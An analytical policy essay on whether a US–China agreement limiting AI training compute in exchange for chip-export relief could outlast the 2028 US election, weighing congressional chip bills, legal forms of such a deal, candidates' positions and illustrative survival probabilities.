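Trump and Xi met in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In September they agreed on the channel for AI incidents, scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, and extended their trade truce by two months. In Shenzhen they agreed on human involvement in military AI, which Bessent described as meaning that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved.

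The United States and China agreed on no limits on computing power at either meeting. After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead, by at least a year in his estimate. That position, as long as he holds it, rules out a deal in which both countries cap their AI training, but not one in which only China does.

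Bessent also said that the agreement on military AI would not affect competition between the two countries. The Commerce Department issued its rule on overseas data centers in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. The two governments can evidently cooperate on accidents and weapons while the United States tightens its chip controls, so that cooperation is weak evidence of progress on chips.

Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful. Wang told CBS News that the emphasis on working groups and crisis communications suggested an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders. The next test will be the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump will host Xi again.

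### The midterm elections and the parties' positions on chips

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3 and take control on January 3, 2027. By December 1 they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. If every member votes, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators to approve a treaty. To override a veto of new chip limits, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans.

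Those Republican votes may be available for chip controls. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2 and its version of the Chip Security Act 42 to 0. Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren lead the Senate's OVERWATCH bill. The House's Republican speaker and the Democrat set to succeed him both support chip restrictions in the defense bill.

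The main disagreement is between Congress and the president. During Xi's September visit, the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, accused Trump of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". Warren wanted Congress to set the policy by law rather than leave it to negotiations with Beijing. The White House replied that Trump had the most rigorous export controls in modern history and that Biden had let critical technology flow overseas. Both sides claimed to be tougher on China, without defending chip sales as good in themselves.

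Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told The Wall Street Journal that Democrats hope to take the national security issue from the Republicans, and the newspaper expects them to use it in the 2028 presidential campaign. If the defense bill fails, Democrats are likely to pursue stricter controls next year. Some Republicans have also begun to criticize Trump openly on China, which few did before the election. A Democratic president in 2029 might still find reasons to trade chips for limits on Chinese AI, but the party's leaders are currently committing themselves to stricter controls.

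### How Chinese commentators read the election

Chinese scholars treated the result as a normal swing. In Global Times (2026), a newspaper published by the *People's Daily*, Zhang Jiadong of Fudan University attributed it to a "pendulum effect", in which neither American party can keep the public's approval for long. Zhang warned against making too much of the result, but thought divided government could make American foreign policy less coherent, because a president often needs Congress to carry out specific plans. Zhu Ying of the Southwest University of Political Science and Law expected the new Congress to be louder on technology and national security, but thought both countries would still benefit from stable relations.

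These comments are limited evidence of what officials in Beijing believe, because a party newspaper chose them and neither scholar was specifically discussing chip policy or American promises. They do suggest that informed Chinese observers regard changes of party in Washington as routine. Anyone who expects such changes will presumably allow for them when judging an American offer.

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called the elections a domestic affair and said China was ready to keep working on the understandings the two heads of state had reached. Beijing has been much more critical of the bills in Congress, saying earlier in the year that such measures would "severely undermine the international economic and trade order" and disrupt the supply of semiconductors.

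## Whether a US compute deal would survive past 2028

If the United States and China signed a compute deal in 2027 or early 2028, a reasonable test of its survival would be whether it was still operating at the end of 2029, almost a year into the next presidency. Operating means that the United States is approving the promised licenses without long delays, and that China is keeping its AI training under the agreed ceiling and allowing checks. A deal would fail this test if it stayed formally in force while license applications sat undecided, or if it expired on schedule in December 2028, even though neither side would have broken a promise by letting it expire.

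The Constitution bars Trump from winning another election, so someone else will be president from January 2029, though possibly another Republican. Surviving past 2028 is a fairly lenient test, because a deal could pass it and still end soon after. The Iran nuclear deal was still operating at the end of 2017, Trump's first year in office, but he withdrew the US from it in May 2018.

### Proposals and forecasts

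Neither government is publicly offering such a deal. After the September summit, US trade representative Jamieson Greer said Washington had taken national security export controls "off the table", according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry did not mention export controls in its list of results. One former Trump official told Politico that there was no AI deal to be had and perhaps never would be (Goddard 2026, *Don’t Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit*).

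The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reported that the administration was divided over whether to negotiate with China about AI at all. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued that the United States could neither trust China nor verify what it did, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). The methods that Avellar and Grunewald think feasible within a year partly address his objection, but they are designed for American chips sold abroad, so China's own chips would need other checks.

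Among proposals from outside government, *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* comes closest to a compute deal. It proposes that the two countries govern computing power on equal terms, replacing the controls that Washington now imposes alone. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, want both countries to slow down. They argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China to get a mutual deal.

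That threat might persuade China to negotiate, but it would make American promises of relief harder to believe. Cebul and colleagues found that strength makes a state's threats more convincing and its assurances less so. If China signed because Washington had shown it could hold back Chinese AI, Beijing would know that the next president could do it again.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would set up a US–China executive council and let members change the limits on AI training after the agreement took effect, so that it could keep up with the technology. A new president who disliked the limits could also ask for different ones before deciding to leave.

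*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a much smaller step than a compute deal, an exchange of technical practices that leaves out export controls. Such talks could easily outlast an election because they would involve almost no commitments for a new president to break.

Forecasters think a substantial deal is unlikely. In June 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 9% chance that the US and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. In August 2025, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* gave a 16% chance that both would be party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030, and 25% by 2035. In March 2026, Manifold's thinly traded prediction market *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* gave a 23% chance of one by the end of 2033.

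The two long-range figures are oddly close, given that a moratorium would be a much bigger step than a treaty that might only monitor AI. All these forecasts were made before September, when the leaders of several American AI companies called for slower development. They also cover only whether governments will reach an agreement, not how long they would keep it.

### The promise to relax chip controls

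*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department controls AI chips by setting performance thresholds for two categories of goods, 3A090 and 4A090. A president can therefore allow more chip exports without Congress by having the department raise the thresholds or approve license applications. The chip bills would narrow that power if enacted. While a ban on Blackwell-class chips was in force, a deal could offer only older chips, unless the final law let the president make exceptions.

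Older chips may not be worth much to China. The Korea Times cites an estimate that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 80% of the country's AI server market in 2026. Access to data centers abroad could matter more. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would rent nearly a third of its advanced computing power overseas, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. The November rule now restricts such rentals, but a president could offer to relax it because an agency wrote it. The AI OVERWATCH Act would also restrict remote access, so a president may lose this option.

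If the US government stopped granting licenses, Chinese companies would notice as soon as deliveries ended. A slowdown would be harder to interpret. If the average approval took four months instead of one, the Chinese government could not tell whether the licensing office was short of staff or the president was backing out. Negotiators could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing that an application counts as approved if officials don't decide it within, say, 60 days.

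American chipmakers are the obvious defenders of this half of the deal, but they now have less business in China to protect. Eastland reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the Chinese region in the three months to October, yet has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market is on course to drop from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. A deal could rebuild these sales, but if it were signed in late 2027, they would have little more than a year to recover before the next president took office.

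### The promise to limit American computing power

No current law clearly lets a president limit how much computing power American companies use to train AI. In September the leaders of six large companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommends internal controls and outside audits. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the accord does not legally compel them to change their behavior. If a compute deal relied on a similar pledge, the American government would be promising China limits that it could not make its own companies follow.

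A president who tried to impose a ceiling under emergency powers would invite a lawsuit like the one that ended the 2025 tariffs. A dependable ceiling would therefore need a new law. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats want binding safeguards on AI and might find some Republican support for them, but Trump has resisted anything that could hold the industry back.

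China would also find it much harder to catch the United States breaking this promise. Suppose the deal banned any training run above $10^{26}$ FLOP, and a company secretly broke the limit over 90 days using H100 chips at 40% of their top speed. It would need about

$$\frac{10^{26}}{989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4 \times 90 \times 86{,}400} \approx 32{,}500 \text{ chips}$$

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. In October 2026, ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* put the American stock at the equivalent of more than 30 million H100s. China would have to detect the misuse of roughly one chip in a thousand, which it could hardly do without inspectors or monitoring equipment in American data centers. Many members of Congress would object to both.

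The public might defend a compute limit. In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on slowing down if it meant the country might fall behind (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). A mutual limit that people trusted would ease the worry about falling behind, but if they suspected China of cheating, that worry would become a reason to leave the deal.

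AI companies might not reliably support a deal. Some of their leaders want a slowdown, but researchers and industry experts told the Los Angeles Times that the first company to master recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, might get so far ahead that nobody could catch up. A company that thought it was close would press the president to lift the compute limit just when China most needed it to hold.

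The United States could avoid making this promise by offering only chips, but then China would have less reason to sign. ChinaTalk estimates that China has the equivalent of about one million H100s in Chinese-designed chips and can rent almost another million abroad. A ceiling on China alone would preserve most of its compute gap with the United States, and Goldstein and Salib expect Beijing to refuse that. The deal that the next president would find easiest to keep is therefore probably the least likely to be signed.

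### Four versions of the deal

The deal's legal form would determine how much of it a new president could undo alone. The last column of the table is a judgment based on the politics of late 2026.

| Version | How the United States would carry it out | Who could end it | Chance that the two countries conclude it before 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political commitment | The Commerce Department approves licenses under existing powers | The president, by a statement or by letting licenses stop | Low, but the highest of the four |
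| Executive agreement carried out by agency rule | The department rewrites its rules to allow specified sales | The president, with a new rule | Low |
| Deal backed by statute | Congress orders the department to allow specified sales while China complies | Congress and the president together, or Congress alone over a veto | Very low |
| Article II treaty | Two thirds of the senators voting approve, and Congress probably has to pass a law as well | In practice the president, though any law would remain | Close to zero |

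An agency rule would protect China only slightly better than a political commitment. Officials have to draft and publish a new rule to reverse an old one, which takes some work and makes the change visible. But the November rule on overseas data centers took effect before the public could comment, so a reversal could also be quick.

A statute would do more than a treaty to preserve chip sales, because the president cannot repeal a law. Its weak point would be the condition that China comply. Congress would almost certainly let the president decide whether China had complied, and the president could base that decision on secret intelligence. A statute that required a public finding, or the agreement of an inspection body, would make a false accusation harder.

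The US could also make the two halves of its promise in different legal forms. Trump might relax chip controls by rule in 2027 while a law limiting American computing power waited for Congress. China would then get chips in exchange for accepting its own limits, but could only hope that American limits would follow. North Korea accepted a similar sequence in 1994.

Nyarko's average survival rates would favor the treaty, but they come mostly from routine agreements. For a compute deal, how hard each form is to get approved matters at least as much. A president who insisted on a treaty would probably get no deal, while a political commitment might last only until January 2029.

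### What the 2028 contenders have said

None of the leading 2028 contenders had announced a candidacy when CNN polled Americans in October. Vance and Rubio were tied among Republicans, with 41% happy to support each, while Democrats had no clear favorite (Fakti.bg, *CNN: Only 40% Are Looking Forward to the 2028 Election*). Because no compute deal exists, no contender can have promised to keep or end one, but several have taken positions on one half of such a deal.

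According to *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Vance thinks heavy regulation could give China the advantage. When AI executives asked for government oversight in September, he said it felt like a "Trojan horse". He would therefore probably be reluctant to keep a limit on American computing power. He may be more relaxed about chip sales, since he reportedly helped bring Jensen Huang back as head of Nvidia, but that is weak evidence. Rubio worked on restricting chip sales before Trump overruled him in 2025.

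Most of the Democrats have moved toward tighter control of AI at home. As recently as August, they were avoiding Senator Bernie Sanders's call to pause AI development (Otterbein and Thompson 2026, *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development*). In September, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said a capable president would "lead the world toward an AI treaty", and Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order speeding up a California law on independent oversight and emergency shutdown of AI systems (Colvin 2026, *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*).

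Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania has since said that responsible policy could require slowing advanced AI until companies can show that it is safe, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Democrats Begin Shaping AI Policies Ahead of 2028 Presidential Race* (2026). Governor Wes Moore of Maryland wants humans to stay in control of increasingly autonomous systems. Both positions would be easier than Vance's to reconcile with an agreement with China to limit American computing power, though neither is a promise of one.

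Democrats are more critical of giving China chips. At Huang's Senate hearing in December, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona accused him of putting money ahead of national security. A Democratic president might therefore want to keep the limits on AI but withdraw the chips China had received in return. If these positions hold, hardly any likely successor would be comfortable with both the limits and the chips. But they have two years to change their minds, and a working deal would give them new reasons to do so.

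### The case that a deal would last

The best reason to expect the deal to survive is that the United States would lose by ending it. China would be free to exceed its ceiling, and the United States would lose the right to see where China keeps its chips and what it does with them. Even a president who had criticized the deal might hesitate to end it, much as Reagan went on observing the main limits of SALT II. Russia's uranium sales similarly lasted because both sides kept getting something they wanted.

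China can also retaliate outside the deal. It restricts exports of minerals such as gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for chips, military equipment and other goods. In November it extended a pause on some of those restrictions. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* credits Chinese retaliation with making Trump back down in the 2025 trade war. The threat of losing mineral supplies would put pressure on a president of either party, even one who would never face voters again. That pressure would weaken if American companies found other suppliers.

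Voters could also help the deal survive, although they would probably punish a successor for breaking it less than they would punish the president who signed it. A successor who lifted the limits would risk blame for any later AI disaster, and that fear might deter an opponent of the deal more than being accused of breaking a promise. It would do little to protect the part of the deal that covers chip sales, which voters would probably judge by whether they approved of selling chips to China.

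Veto players could protect the deal only if Congress had put it into law, and courts could protect it only if that law also let chipmakers sue. Courts might instead weaken a deal that included a payment on chip sales. The Trump administration arranged such a payment in 2025, when it let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the proceeds. Guests on a Lawfare podcast discussed whether this was an unconstitutional export tax.

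China may want limits for its own reasons. In September its spy chief published a warning that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control, and one American official told the Los Angeles Times that the warning reflected private thinking in Xi's government. If Chinese leaders share that fear, they might keep their ceiling for a while after Washington became unreliable about chips, giving a new president time to reconsider.

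### The case that it would not

Much of the American support for relief comes from Trump, who allowed H200 sales against the plans of his own officials and will leave office in January 2029. China has also been more forgiving because of him. Its Commerce Ministry said the November rule violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures, but Beijing then extended the pause on mineral restrictions and a Chinese airline ordered 50 Boeing jets.

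Hindustan Times describes this as a bet that Xi's rapport with Trump can get the two countries through this period. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, spoke of having "some patience" while Washington decides what it wants. A new president would start without that rapport, so Beijing might tolerate a licensing delay in 2028 but suspend its side of the deal over a similar one in 2029.

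A new president could also let the relief lapse without admitting to a breach. Officials could demand more information from each buyer or slightly lower the threshold for a risky chip. Each step would look like routine enforcement, so the president would avoid most of the political penalty. China would have to choose between accepting less than it was promised and being the first to renounce the deal openly.

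China's interests may change just as quickly. As it learns to make better chips, American chips will be worth less to it, and it will have less reason to accept a ceiling. Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a think tank, told ChinaTalk that China imported roughly 90 advanced chipmaking machines a year in 2024–25 and at that rate could approach or match American AI chip production within a decade. The MATCH Act, which is meant to slow this down, would make American chips more valuable to China for longer, but Beijing would also see it as a hostile act by the government asking for its trust.

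The current American position is also too unstable to build a deal on. GZERO Media expects both Trump and his successor to find it hard to keep tightening chip controls while improving relations with China. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group considers a middle path for the controls more likely than either strict enforcement or a more transactional approach to China. On that path, Washington might make small bargains over particular chips. China would have little reason to limit its AI training in exchange for relief that could change every few months.

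### Whether Congress is a greater danger than a change of party

Congress could threaten a US compute deal even if the same party keeps the presidency, because both parties in Congress favor restrictions on chips. Most discussion of American reliability assumes that the main danger is a change of party in the White House. If Congress writes the restrictions into law, relaxing them will require votes in both houses. Such a law could also undo any relief that a president has granted by rule, because that relief has no comparable protection.

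Congress passes a defense bill every year, so opponents of relief get a regular opportunity. A deal signed in early 2027 would meet three more of these bills by the end of 2029. If each had a 10% chance of ending the relief, the relief would survive all three with a probability of

$$0.9^3 \approx 73\%$$

without any change of president. A veto might not save it either, since Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020 and Congress overrode him.

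So far, though, Congress has not taken away relief that a president was determined to give, and it might hesitate to do so if the US were getting verified limits on Chinese AI in return.

The idea is therefore about half right. Congress could stop a president from offering China the best chips, and it could end a deal the president did not fight for. But if Congress left the decision to the executive branch, the next president's own views would matter most, and those don't divide neatly by party. Leeds and her colleagues would record no change of supporting coalition if Rubio followed Trump, yet he might be more likely to end chip relief than some Democrats would have been a few years ago. A change of party matters more for the limits on American computing power, where Vance and the leading Democrats are much further apart.

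### An illustration with assumed numbers

Suppose a deal has an 80% chance of still operating when the next president takes office in January 2029, and the successor then keeps it to the end of the year with a probability of either 40% or 70%. Its overall chance of survival is

$$0.80 \times 0.40 = 32\% \quad\text{or}\quad 0.80 \times 0.70 = 56\%$$

These are assumptions, not estimates from data. The seven comparable agreements are too few to settle which is closer.

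The 80% estimate may be too high. Two defense bills before January 2029, each with a 10% chance of ending the relief, would alone lower it to 81%, leaving almost no room for the risk of a Chinese violation or of Trump changing his mind. The estimate should rise if the final text of this year's defense bill lets the president make exceptions for an agreement with China, or if the Commerce Department approves most applications under the November rule. A few months of licenses granted on time would be better evidence than any summit statement. The estimate should fall if inspectors find undeclared Chinese chips, or if the new Congress makes stricter controls an early priority.

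The gap between a 40% and a 70% chance of survival depends mainly on how likely a hostile successor would be to keep the deal. Suppose the next president is equally likely to be friendly or hostile to it. If the deal is only a political commitment, a friendly president might have a 70% chance of keeping it and a hostile one 10%, which averages 40%. If Congress has written the deal into law and both countries are benefiting, those figures might be 90% and 50%, which averages 70%. Two thirds of the improvement comes from the hostile president becoming more likely to keep the deal, so a partner should care most about protections that would hold against a president who wanted to leave.

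The higher figure would be more plausible if, before the election, likely nominees in both parties defended the deal, prominent opponents of chip sales voted for it, or American companies signed long contracts that depended on it. A nominee's promise to end the deal would justify a figure below 40%, since Trump kept similar promises about the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris Agreement. An expiry date early in 2029 would also lower the figure.

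A deal containing both American promises would be less likely to survive intact than a deal containing only one. If a successor had a 70% chance of keeping each promise and the two decisions were independent, the chance of keeping both would be 49%, and the overall figure would fall from 56% to 39%. The decisions might not be independent, because a president who valued the deal would want to keep all of it. But the contenders' current positions suggest that some would like one promise and dislike the other.

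All these figures assume that the two governments sign a deal. In June, Metaculus put the chance of an agreement to limit frontier AI at 9%. Multiplying that by 32% or 56% gives a chance of about 3% to 5% that the two countries will reach a deal and still be carrying it out at the end of 2029. That is too high for a compute deal, because the forecast also covers agreements without chip relief. But the forecast was made before the alarm over AI in September, which may have made some agreement more likely.
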